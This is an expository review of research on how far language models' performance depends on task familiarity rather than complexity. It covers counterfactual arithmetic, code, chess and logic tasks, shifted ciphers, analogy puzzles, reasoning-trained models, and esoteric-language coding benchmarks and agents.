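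In the room task, swapping north and south usually lowered performance the least, and PaLM-2 with step-by-step prompting improved from 84% to 95%. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the vertical axis increases upwards in some plotting software and downwards in others, so models had probably seen both.

### Longer sums and worked examples

Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 longer sums, and then up to sixteen worked examples of two-digit addition. They used step-by-step prompting throughout. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

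| Condition | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, no examples | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Three digits, no examples | 56.8 | 32.2 | 87.1 | 24.2 | 33.2 |
| Four digits, no examples | 24.0 | 14.6 | 83.4 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Two digits, one example | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| Two digits, four examples | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
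| Two digits, sixteen examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

As the numbers grew, accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign of memory, because recalling an answer should not get much harder as problems get longer. But GPT-4 can hardly have memorised the roughly 81 million four-digit sums. Small errors in each column could also produce much of the pattern. If GPT-4's errors in different columns were independent, doubling the number of columns would square its accuracy. In base 9 that predicts 14.9% (0.386²), and GPT-4 scored 14.6%. In base 10 it predicts 96.4%, and GPT-4 scored only 83.4%. The slow fall in base 10 may therefore reflect how rarely GPT-4 made a mistake in any one column.

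By this calculation, GPT-4 should have got about 55% of four-digit sums in base 16 right, but it got 9.1%, which is worse than in base 9. It did better in base 8, the other common base, than in bases 9 and 11 at every length, so only base 16 lost its advantage. People often write four-digit numbers in base 16 but rarely add them by hand, so GPT-4's training data may have included few of those sums.

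Each worked example added the columns one at a time and explained the carry. In base 8, a single example raised GPT-4's accuracy from 60.2% to 97.3%. In bases 11 and 16, one example lowered its accuracy, possibly because these bases use letters as extra digits, and accuracy recovered only with more examples. With sixteen examples, GPT-4 did about as well in base 9 as in base 16, so the examples had apparently offset any advantage that training had given it in base 16.

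Improvement was slowing by then, and Wu and colleagues doubt that more examples would close the remaining gap with base 10. Still, GPT-4's base-9 score rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, which shows that it could carry out most of the procedure. Its first score mainly measured how well it did so without examples.

### Python that counts from one

Python numbers the items in a list from 0, so item 4 of "qrstu" is "u". Wu and colleagues described an invented language called ThonPy, which is identical to Python except that it counts from 1, as R and MATLAB do, so item 4 is "t". The models had to work out what short programs would print, in 113 tests where the two languages give different results.

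| Model, with step-by-step prompting | Python | ThonPy | ThonPy comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.0% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Claude | 36.3% | 6.2% | 37.3% |

The check asked for the results of simple expressions like the one above. GPT-3.5 and Claude mostly failed it, so only GPT-4's fall is of much use as evidence about applying a rule that the model had understood. Even for GPT-4, understanding and application are hard to separate. A program with a loop may look up an item many times. If GPT-4 got each lookup right 90.9% of the time, independently, about eleven lookups per test would explain the whole fall.

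GPT-4 also did worse at writing programs in ThonPy. On 53 problems where it matters whether indexing starts at zero or one, its first attempt was correct 82.5% of the time in Python and 40.5% in ThonPy.

### Judging chess openings and arguments

In most of these tasks the model produces an answer, but in two it verifies something it is given. In one of those two, it judges whether a four-move chess opening is legal. In the altered version, the knights and bishops swap starting squares, so White can open by moving a knight to g3 but not to f3, the reverse of ordinary chess. Checking an opening takes the same steps in both versions.

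With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 judged 87.8% of openings correctly in ordinary chess and 53.6% with the knights and bishops swapped, where guessing would give 50%. It had no trouble with the comprehension check, which asked where those pieces start. The other three models were not much better than guessing even at ordinary chess, so their results are weak evidence about the altered version.

On the altered arrangement, GPT-4 scored more like a model that was guessing, or that gave nearly the same verdict every time, than one that kept applying the ordinary rules. Every opening in the test was legal in one arrangement and illegal in the other. A model that always judged by the ordinary arrangement would have been right about the altered one only about 12% of the time.

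In the other task, the model classifies a conclusion as necessarily true, necessarily false or neither, based on a set of premises. Wu and colleagues took 81 arguments from FOLIO, a collection of logic problems written in ordinary English, and rewrote their premises to contradict common sense. In an example they invented, all corgis are reptiles and all reptiles are plants, so all corgis are plants. The conclusion follows, although every statement is false. The researchers prompted the models to use no outside knowledge. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7% with step-by-step prompting, and PaLM-2's from 88.9% to 74.1%.

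The request has the same format in both versions, so the difference in performance must come from the content. Part of it, though, comes from how Wu and colleagues chose the arguments. They kept only those whose premises GPT-4 believed and whose conclusions it could have judged correctly from its beliefs alone, so it could do well on the original arguments without using logic, a shortcut that the altered versions removed.

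A second analysis is less exposed to this problem because it used all 1,204 FOLIO problems in their original form. Wu and colleagues asked each model to label the premises and conclusion true, false or uncertain, then used these labels to predict which problems it would get right. Models did better when they labeled more of the premises true and when their label for the conclusion matched the correct answer to the problem. They did worse when they labeled more premises false or uncertain. Most of these effects were statistically significant. A model's judgment of whether an argument is valid therefore depended partly on whether it judged the statements in it to be true.

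The card game SET allows a rough comparison between finding an answer and checking one under the same altered rule. Each card has a colour, a shape, a shading and a number of symbols. Three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. In the altered game, exactly two of the cards must have the same number of symbols. In the main task, the model received twelve cards and two members of a set, and had to identify the third. In the comprehension check, it received three cards and had to determine whether they formed a set.

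| GPT-4's task | Ordinary rule | Altered rule |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the third card | 100% | 21% |
| Finding the third card, step by step | 100% | 61% |
| Judging three cards | 89% | 74% |
| Judging three cards, step by step | 100% | 96% |

The altered rule lowered accuracy much less when the model had to judge an answer than when it had to find one. The difference is too large to come only from guessing being easier with two possible answers. If a model guesses at random on every question it can't solve, a score of 61% when choosing among the ten remaining cards means that it solves about 57% of the questions, while a score of 96% on yes-or-no questions means that it solves 92%.

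However, the altered rule also makes finding the third card harder in itself. Under the ordinary rule, two cards determine the third, so a player can work out what it must be before looking for it. Under the altered rule, two different cards would complete the set, so the player has to check which one is on the table. Judging whether three given cards form a set doesn't require this extra step.

### Grading sums in base 9

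Addition makes a better comparison, because a grader can check a written solution one column at a time. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a test for language models that grade other models' answers. Zeng, Yu and colleagues adapted the base-9 task in an appendix, where the grader sees an addition problem and two worked solutions and has to pick the better one.

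For 75 + 48 in base 9, one solution gave the correct answer, 134. The other was presented as base-9 addition but followed base-10 rules and gave 123. Zeng and colleagues then used the same two solutions with an instruction to add in base 10, which made the second one correct. They showed every pair in both orders, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Grader and prompt | Base 10 | Base 9 |
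|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, general grading rules | 63.9% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4, rules and reasoning before the verdict | 84.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4, rules, its own criteria and its own answer first | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| PaLM-2, rules, its own criteria and its own answer first | 92.6% | 52.8% |

A score of 21.3% is far below chance. GPT-4's answers followed base-10 arithmetic about four times out of five, even though the instructions specified base 9. Reasoning before answering raised its score by 20 points in base 10 but only one point in base 9.

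The selection of problems probably exaggerated this difference. Zeng and colleagues wanted sums that the grader could not easily solve itself, so they used base-9 sums that GPT-4 had got right with sixteen worked examples but wrong with four or fewer. GPT-4 was most likely to make mistakes on these sums, perhaps by adding in base 10. The set was also small, and the percentages are consistent with 54 pairs. The selection did not depend on PaLM-2's answers, so the 40-point difference in its scores is better evidence that the unfamiliar base made grading harder. The remaining models mostly chose a solution by its position or scored near 50% in both bases.

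GPT-4's recovery to 93.5% is surprising because it came from having GPT-4 solve sums it had previously got wrong and compare its results with the solutions. Zeng and colleagues had assumed that checking the columns would be easier than solving the problem. The criteria GPT-4 wrote may also have reminded it to check which base each solution used. Zeng and colleagues tested writing criteria and solving the sums only together, so it is unclear which step helped.

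### Altered tasks may be harder in themselves

The altered rule for the third card in SET adds work, and Wu and colleagues mention other changes that do the same. Base 11 has one more digit symbol than base 10, and sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average. To recall a melody in an unusual key, a musician may first recall it in the usual key and then shift each note. Wu and colleagues add that a model's reliance on this two-step method could itself result from learning the melody in one key.

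This objection weakens any comparison between a default task and an altered one. It applies less to comparisons between two altered tasks, such as base 16 with base 9, or drop D with a string tuned to F. All four models added two-digit numbers better in base 16 than in base 9, and GPT-4 did better in drop D than with the string at F, even though the more common version was further from the default in both cases.

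Other flaws could make the effect look too small. Some altered versions may have been common in the training text. A model might also get around an altered rule by translating the problem back into its familiar form. If an argument about dogs is rewritten to be about headphones, for instance, the model can change the headphones back to dogs and recall the original. Wu and colleagues suspect that this is why the logic scores stayed fairly high.

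Wu and colleagues argue that a system with a general concept of addition would apply it in any base. This is their reply to readers who may find the results trivial because models naturally do better on what they have seen most. The results also count against the complexity account wherever the two versions of a task require the same steps.

### People, models and shuffled alphabets

Wu and colleagues did not test people on the altered tasks. They suggest that people might also do worse when time is limited, but could adapt if they had enough time to reason and check their work. Later experiments on letter puzzles provide some evidence on this.

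Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that GPT-3 could solve analogy problems without training on them, and that it often matched or beat people. In one type of problem, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m".

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such problems to 263 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The problems used the normal alphabet, alphabets with 2 to 20 letters out of place, or made-up alphabets of symbols, and the solver could always see the alphabet in use. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse with the altered ones, especially the symbols. Across all alphabets, people got 75% of these problems right,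 GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%.

People's accuracy also dropped substantially with symbols when the puzzles required one further step of abstraction, such as reversing the order of the letters. On the hardest problems, people and models did poorly with every alphabet. These results cover only accuracy, so people may also have slowed down on the altered alphabets without making more mistakes.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to a paper by Lewis and Mitchell and to similar work by Hodel and West. They argued that the models failed at counting but could still reason by analogy. In their view, a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the shuffled alphabet, and language models are bad at finding positions in a list.

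To test this, they used a single alphabet that began "x y l k w b f z t n". GPT-4 did much worse than people. They then tried a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, without telling it how to use this ability. It usually wrote code to look up the positions of the letters, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's. It solved 40 of 60 problems that involved moving one place along the alphabet and 30 of 60 that involved moving two. People also found the two-place problems harder.

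Webb and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 could have seen the problems in training, because Hodel and West had published them before its training ended. They tested it on a newly shuffled alphabet and got nearly the same results. Of the model's 50 errors, 23 (46%) followed a different rule that also fitted the example, such as swapping the second and fourth letters instead of sorting all five. In the earlier Lewis and Mitchell study, 39% of people's errors were of this kind.

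Lewis and Mitchell disagree that these problems require counting. To change the last letter of a string to the one after it, a solver only needs to find that letter in the alphabet shown and read the next one. Their comprehension checks asked GPT-4 to do this, and it named the next letter correctly every time, in both shuffled and symbol alphabets. They also note that code helped less with sorting and repairing a broken sequence, where converting letters to numbers is less useful.

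The checks are evidence against the simplest version of the counting explanation, at least for one-place problems. GPT-4 might still lose track when it has to look up several letters and work out the rule at once. But even if Webb and colleagues are right about the source of the failure, the familiarity of the alphabet still matters. A model that has memorized the normal alphabet can find the letter after "l" without counting, and the shuffled alphabet exposes the weakness by making that knowledge useless.

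Counting is a less plausible explanation for another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They used grids of digits with one missing entry to fill in, normally in the bottom right corner. When they moved the gap to random positions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%. In a simple test, GPT-4 located the gap in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4 or to people. A gap at the end can be filled by continuing the text, which is what language models are mainly trained to do, so the position of the gap may have mattered more than the symbols around it.

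## Reasoning-trained models on rare ciphers and rare programming languages

Most of the models in these experiments answered immediately or after a short chain of thought. Since late 2024, AI companies have also trained models to write a long chain of thought before answering, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. A long chain of thought could remove the effect of familiarity, because many rare tasks break down into common steps. But the errors a model makes in those steps could still depend on what is common in text.

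### Errors inside a chain of thought

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, looked for such errors in three models that answer without long reasoning unless prompted: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. The models decoded one seven-letter word at a time, at every shift from 1 to 25. The researchers sorted the words into five groups of 100 by the probability that GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, assigned to them. The most probable group had ordinary words such as "mariner", and the least probable had strings such as "xcbrouw".

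GPT-4 decoded an average of 32% of words correctly on shift ciphers when the prompt included an example that decoded one letter per line. Without those steps, it scored zero at most shifts. It was nearly perfect when the same task used numbers instead of letters, so that decoding a 5 at a shift of 13 meant calculating (5 − 13) mod 26 = 18. GPT-4 could therefore do the arithmetic, and its mistakes came from working with letters and words.

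Decoding a letter shifted by n takes n moves back or 26 − n moves forward through the alphabet, so the shortest route takes min(n, 26 − n) moves. Suppose, for illustration, that each move succeeds 99% of the time. At a shift of 1, a seven-letter word takes 7 moves and comes out right 93% of the time (0.99⁷). At a shift of 12, it takes 84 moves and comes out right 43% of the time. Under this assumption, a shift of 25 is as easy as a shift of 1, and a shift of 13 is the hardest.

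GPT-4's accuracy fell between shifts of 1 and 12 and recovered at the highest shifts, as this model predicts, but it also rose sharply at 13. Accuracy also depended on how probable the word was. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable words and 26% of the least probable. The other two models showed similar patterns.

Prabhakar and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much each of several factors changed GPT-4's chance of being right. The probability of the answer, the frequency of the shift in C4 and the number of moves had significant effects, but the probability of the enciphered input did not. The effect of the number of moves is better evidence against Chollet's strong claim than the letter-counting results are, because most shifts between 1 and 12 are rare and accuracy still fell as they got longer.

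The rise at a shift of 13 may not be due entirely to memory. At shifts of 20 to 23, GPT-4 sometimes moved the right number of places in the wrong direction. At 13, that mistake still gives the correct letter, because the alphabet has 26 letters. Comparing the letters GPT-4 wrote in its steps with the word it gave at the end provides better evidence of memory.

| Shift and word group | Letters right, word right | Letters right, word wrong | Letters wrong, word right | Letters wrong, word wrong |
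|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, most probable words | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| 4, least probable words | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| 13, most probable words | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13, least probable words | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

GPT-4 often wrote the wrong letters and then the right word. For example, it might write S, T, A, Z and then answer "stay". This helps when the answer is an ordinary word but hurts when the answer is an improbable one. At a shift of 4, GPT-4 got all the letters right for 21 such words and then gave the wrong word for 14 of them.

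After getting their letters wrong, GPT-4 still recovered 19 of the improbable words at a shift of 13, but only one at a shift of 4. A preference for ordinary words can't explain the 19 recoveries. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could also get the answer directly from the enciphered text at the familiar shift of 13. The wrong letters may also have been closer to the right ones at that shift, and so easier to correct.

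GPT-4's gains still depended mostly on writing out the letters in the chain. When the prompt told it to write asterisks and think of the letters silently, its scores fell to about the level it had reached with no steps. Mistakes in the example barely affected the scores, even when it showed a shift of 14 under a description of a shift of 13, so the example apparently supplied little more than a format.

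### o1-preview and the ceiling

GPT-4's chains of thought might be unreliable because it had learned to imitate text and follow instructions but had not been trained to reason well. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their original study on o1-preview, an early reasoning-trained model that OpenAI released in September 2024.

o1-preview did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks: decoding ciphers, writing Pig Latin, forming acronyms, applying a linear formula and sorting words. It formed 100% of first-letter acronyms correctly and 99.9% of second-letter ones, which GPT-4 had almost always got wrong.

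Scores this high can hide a difference between tasks, a problem known as a ceiling effect. Suppose a model makes one mistake in every 10,000 steps of a common task and one in every 1,000 steps of a rare one. On ten-step problems, it will get 99.9% right on the common task and 99.0% on the rare one, and a test with 100 examples will probably not detect the difference. At the same error rates, it will get about 90% and 37% right on problems with 1,000 steps.

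McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. For sorting, they used only words beginning with "i", so that the order depended on later letters. o1-preview was substantially better at sorting these words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. For ciphers, they varied the probability of the answer. o1-preview did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 when the answer was a probable sentence, but better with a shift of 13 when the answer was less probable.

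Output probability had a large effect even without these changes. o1-preview's accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. GPT-4, without writing out steps, had scored 13% and 51% on the same task. o1-preview's scores were much higher, but the gap between them was no smaller. Accuracy on Pig Latin, article swapping and word reversal also depended on how probable the answer was.

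McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations for why the effect survived. A model trained mainly on prediction may still favour probable text as it writes each step. It may also compare several lines of reasoning and choose one that leads to a plausible answer. In either case, more reasoning would not necessarily remove the bias.

### Reasoning tokens as a measure of difficulty

OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought but reported how many tokens it contained. These counts can show a difference in difficulty when accuracy is at its ceiling, because a model can do more work on a harder problem and still get it right. Psychologists use response times in a similar way when people make few mistakes.

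On the cipher and acronym tasks, o1-preview used far more tokens for the rare version than for the common one, although its accuracy was nearly the same on both. On the other three tasks, it used similar numbers of tokens for both versions. In all four tests of output probability, it tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable.

A task can take more tokens for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Finding the second letter of a word rather than the first may require writing down two letters, which would lengthen the chain even for a model trained equally on both tasks. Unusual words also tend to contain more tokens, so copying them into the chain lengthens it. The comparison between shifts of 12 and 13 is cleaner because the rare shift, 12, is one place shorter. If o1-preview recalled the letter pairs for 13 but worked out those for 12, that would explain the difference, but this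 cannot be checked because its chain is hidden.

Differences in token use between models are even harder to interpret. A model may use fewer tokens because the task is easy for it, because it found a better method, or because it stopped before solving the task.

Later cipher tests do not show whether the effect has shrunk since o1-preview. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning-trained model, on a shift cipher with a shift of 12. GPT-4o got between 0% and 36% of ordinary texts exactly right, depending on the test setting. In one pair of examples at a shift of 6, it decoded a text correctly after listing the letter pairs, but made a mistake when it encoded another text without writing out any steps.

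*CipherBank* (2025) tested models including the reasoning-trained DeepSeek-R1 and reports that all of them often failed on Swap-Pairs and on the Vigenère cipher, which changes the shift from letter to letter. Vigenère is famous but takes more work per letter than a plain shift, so failures on it could reflect complexity. A test of familiarity would need a second cipher that takes the same amount of work.

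### Eighty problems in five obscure languages

Programming allows harder tests, because the same problem can be solved in a common language and a rare one. Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 problems for *EsoLang-Bench*, from adding two numbers to converting Roman numerals into ordinary ones, and asked models to solve them in five esoteric languages. Programmers invent such languages as jokes or challenges and rarely use them for practical work. Sharma and Chopra estimated how common each language is by counting the GitHub repositories labelled with its name.

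| Language | How it works | GitHub repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands move along a tape of memory cells and change them | 2,028 |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning | 125 |
| Befunge-98 | The program is a grid, and execution can travel across it in four directions | 86 |
| Unlambda | There are no variables, only functions applied to other functions | 25 |
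| Shakespeare | Programs are plays, and the adjectives in the dialogue determine numbers | 11 |

Python has 684,596 repositories, about 340 times as many as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare. These ratios are rough. An earlier abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* gave a range of 1,000 to 100,000, and the "whitespace" label may include projects for tidying up spaces in ordinary text, just as counts of "ROT2" include mentions of a gene.

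The five models were GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Each received a description of the language and was tested with five strategies. The first gave the model one attempt with no examples, and the second added three solved problems. In the other three, the model could revise its program up to five times after an interpreter, the software that runs the program, had tested it. The model revised the program alone, with a second model call acting as a critic, or with separate calls for planning, coding and criticism. A problem counted as solved only if the program passed all six tests. The table shows the highest percentage of the 80 problems that any model solved.

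| Strategy | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Unlambda | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 2.5 | 6.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Three examples | 3.8 | 8.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Revision with test results | 6.2 | 11.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Revision with a critic | 3.8 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Planner, coder and critic | 5.0 | 8.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

In the esoteric languages, the highest score was nine problems out of 80, and no model solved a problem above the easiest of the four difficulty levels. In Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80, and Qwen3 and Kimi solved 79.

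Examples raised the average score by 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. By contrast, worked examples helped GPT-4 a great deal with base-9 addition. Examples may help more when an unfamiliar language resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra cite *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, a 2025 workshop paper in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a very condensed relative of Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

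All five models scored zero on Whitespace, which may have more to do with producing invisible text in a chat reply than with writing the program. The main text of "EsoLang-Bench" says the solved examples don't give away answers, but an appendix lists the Whitespace examples as "Print Hello World", "Sum Two Integers" and "Sum From 1 To N", all of which are among the 80 problems. If that list is right, a model could have earned three points out of 80 by copying, but none earned any. Sharma and Chopra checked that the models' tokens can represent Whitespace programs, and found that the models kept adding visible text even when told not to.

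### Equal power and unequal length

Sharma and Chopra compare these languages with Python because all of them are Turing-complete, meaning that with enough memory each can compute anything the others can. They argue that this separates whether a problem is solvable from whether the language is familiar. But a language can be able to express a solution and still make it extremely long. If L_P(f) is the length of the shortest Python program that computes f, and L_B(f) the length of the shortest Brainfuck program that does so, the theory guarantees only that

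L_B(f) ≤ a × L_P(f) + c

Here c is the length of a Python interpreter written in Brainfuck, and a is the number of Brainfuck commands needed to store one character of Python. For a short program, c is so large that this limit is almost meaningless.

Adding two integers requires a much longer program in Brainfuck than in Python. The Python program `print(sum(map(int,input().split())))` is 36 characters long. In Brainfuck, each memory cell holds a number from 0 to 255, and the program receives its input one character at a time. To add −50 and −25, it has to recognise the minus signs, turn the digits into numbers, calculate the sum and turn the result back into characters. One of the tests adds 999 and 1, so the program also has to store numbers across several cells. A later experiment produced a 24,500-character Brainfuck program that passed every test, though it was probably far from the shortest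 possible.

The length of these programs could by itself cause most of the failures. If a model wrote each character correctly 99.99% of the time, a 36-character program would be right 99.6% of the time, and a 24,500-character program only 9% of the time. The limit of 32,000 tokens per response was ample for Python but much tighter for long Brainfuck programs, especially if it also covered the model's hidden reasoning.

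Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages are hard by design, but argue in an appendix that difficulty alone does not push scores down to single digits, because AI systems have won medals in mathematics competitions and discovered new algorithms. Those achievements show that a system can solve hard problems, but they have little to do with writing thousands of fragile commands without a mistake. Their comparison with Rust, a less common mainstream language in which models still do well, is more relevant. But Rust has variables and functions, so it differs from Brainfuck in difficulty as well as familiarity.

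The scores don't follow the repository counts either. Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Brainfuck or Whitespace but had the highest scores, while Whitespace had the lowest. Across the five languages, the rank correlation between repositories and best score is only 0.1, though five languages are too few to establish much.

Sharma and Chopra find a clearer pattern in the kinds of error. Without examples, only 15 to 20% of GPT-5.4's programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 were invalid code, and the most common failure was a program that ran but gave the wrong output. In the other three languages, 70 to 100% of its programs failed before they could run. Sharma and Chopra attribute this to those three languages being scarcer, but by their own count Befunge-98 is scarcer than Whitespace, one of the three.

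Switching between two equally powerful languages therefore changes the task itself, unlike switching a cipher's shift from 13 to 12. The 89-point difference between the Python score and the best score in an esoteric language reflects the combined effect of unfamiliarity, awkward design and length, so it gives at most an upper limit on the effect of familiarity on these problems.

### Agents that use Python to write Brainfuck

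In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the same problems to coding agents, which are models connected to software that lets them edit files and run commands. The agents could test their programs locally as often as they liked and submit each solution up to three times, and they kept their files from one problem to the next. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. These are the percentages of problems each agent solved.

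| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

In the earlier test, GPT-5.4 solved at most 11.2% of the problems in any of these languages. Its training had not changed since then, so the small amount of esoteric code it had seen did not set a fixed limit on its scores. Kimi K2.5 had the same opportunities to run code but still scored near zero in every language except Whitespace.

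Every agent did better in Whitespace than in Brainfuck, although Brainfuck has about 16 times as many repositories. The difference probably comes more from the design of the languages than from their familiarity. Whitespace has numbers, labels and jumps, so a line of ordinary code translates into a few of its instructions, whereas Brainfuck has to build all of these from single steps. Familiarity may still contribute, since Whitespace's instructions resemble those of assembly languages, which are common.

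The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it themselves. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming. To add two integers, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed.

When the researchers prohibited generators, Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Even so, GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the 80 problems, compared with 6.2% when it could revise its program only five times.

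A generator lets the agent work in a familiar language, but it also lets the agent name memory cells and reuse tested code, so these results do not separate the effect of familiarity from that of complexity. Opus 4.6's results with different generator languages hint that familiarity matters. It solved 64 problems with Python, 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, which is less common than the other two. However, GPT-5.4 solved 79 with Python and 79 with Rust.

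For two of the weaker agents, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, the main obstacle was building reliable arithmetic out of Brainfuck's very simple commands. Sonnet solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without written advice to use a generator. It solved 64 with a small Python library for storing numbers, doing decimal arithmetic and printing results, which contained no solutions to the problems. With the same library, GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53, but Haiku 4.5 only from 4 to 7.

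Comparing models by token count is tricky, since the count in a long session also depends on how soon the agent found a good method. Opus 4.6 solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half the tokens that Sonnet 4.6 used, because it had found a reusable method early.

### The size of the effect in current models

No published test seems to have measured how much familiarity matters to the strongest models of late 2026 on equally complex tasks. The closest matched comparison is still a test of o1-preview, where familiarity had almost no effect on accuracy on ordinary versions of the tasks but did have an effect on harder ones. Newer models would probably score near 100% on those harder versions too, so a new test would need to use longer problems, measure token counts, or both.

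GPT-5.4's near-perfect scores as an agent show that a model that can run code can solve short programming problems even in rare languages. Because the scores don't measure effort, the rare languages may still have taken more work. To find out, researchers would have to give the same agent the same problems in Python and compare the number of tokens, test runs and failed submissions.

Arithmetic in unusual bases is still used to test reasoning-trained models. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tests models from the DeepSeek, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families on addition and multiplication in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of one to ten digits. Varying the length should help avoid a ceiling effect. But each combination of task, base and length has only 50 problems, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Numbers are also longer in base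 7 than in base 10, so this comparison lacks the advantage of comparing base 16 with base 9, where the more familiar base was also the more complex one.

Sharma and Chopra propose a more direct experiment, in which researchers would invent small languages with equally complex rules and vary how much of each a model sees in training. Any consistent difference in accuracy or effort between the languages would then come from exposure, which the researchers would know exactly instead of estimating it from GitHub or C4.

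## Puzzles and long multiplication: when the size of the problem decides

Testing Chollet's strong claim that complexity plays no part requires making a problem larger while keeping the procedure the same, because tasks of equal complexity can't show whether complexity matters. Long multiplication and certain puzzles are suitable, since they can be made larger without changing their rules.

### Multiplication as a graph of steps

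In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) drew multiplication as a graph. Each point is a number that appears in the working, and arrows connect it to the results that depend on it. For 7 × 49, the starting points are the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, which means writing 3 and carrying 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, and adding the carried 6 makes 34. Joining 34 and 3 gives 343. The longest chain in this graph has four steps: multiply, carry, add and join. Dziri and colleagues call this length the reasoning depth.

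The graph grows quickly as the numbers get longer. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit multiplications, and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25, not counting the additions. GPT-4 got 59% of the three-digit products right without examples, and its accuracy fell to near zero on the largest products. Accuracy also fell with size on logic grid puzzles and on a problem of choosing numbers from a list.

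Even when the whole product was wrong, parts of it were often right. Dziri and colleagues predicted which parts by calculating how much of the uncertainty about an output digit Y disappears once some input digits X are known:

RelativeIG(Y, X) = [H(Y) − H(Y | X)] / H(Y)

The last digits of two numbers completely determine the last digit of their product. For three-digit numbers, knowing the first digits removes about 79% of the uncertainty about the product's first digit. But knowing the last digits removes only about 10% of the uncertainty about the product's second-to-last digit. Models learned these shortcuts, which work for the first and last digits of a product but help little with the digits in between.

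None of this refutes the strong claim yet, because long products are also rare on the web.

### Training on millions of products

To make the task familiar, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. These covered nearly every pair of numbers up to three digits by three or four digits by two, except some held back for testing. The trained model was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training on worked solutions gave the same pattern. So did training for much longer, which cost $50,000 for answers alone and $40,000 for worked solutions.

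Dziri and colleagues see this as a failure to learn the general procedure. It is also roughly what the strong claim predicts, since the model succeeded only where its training had covered the task. A smaller experiment in their appendix fits the strong claim less well. They trained GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, from scratch on 90 million multiplication problems with numbers of up to four digits, using a separate token for each digit. It still failed at multiplying two three-digit numbers, although there are only 810,000 such pairs and its training covered problems of that size. Exposure alone was not enough for this model, though different training might have worked better.

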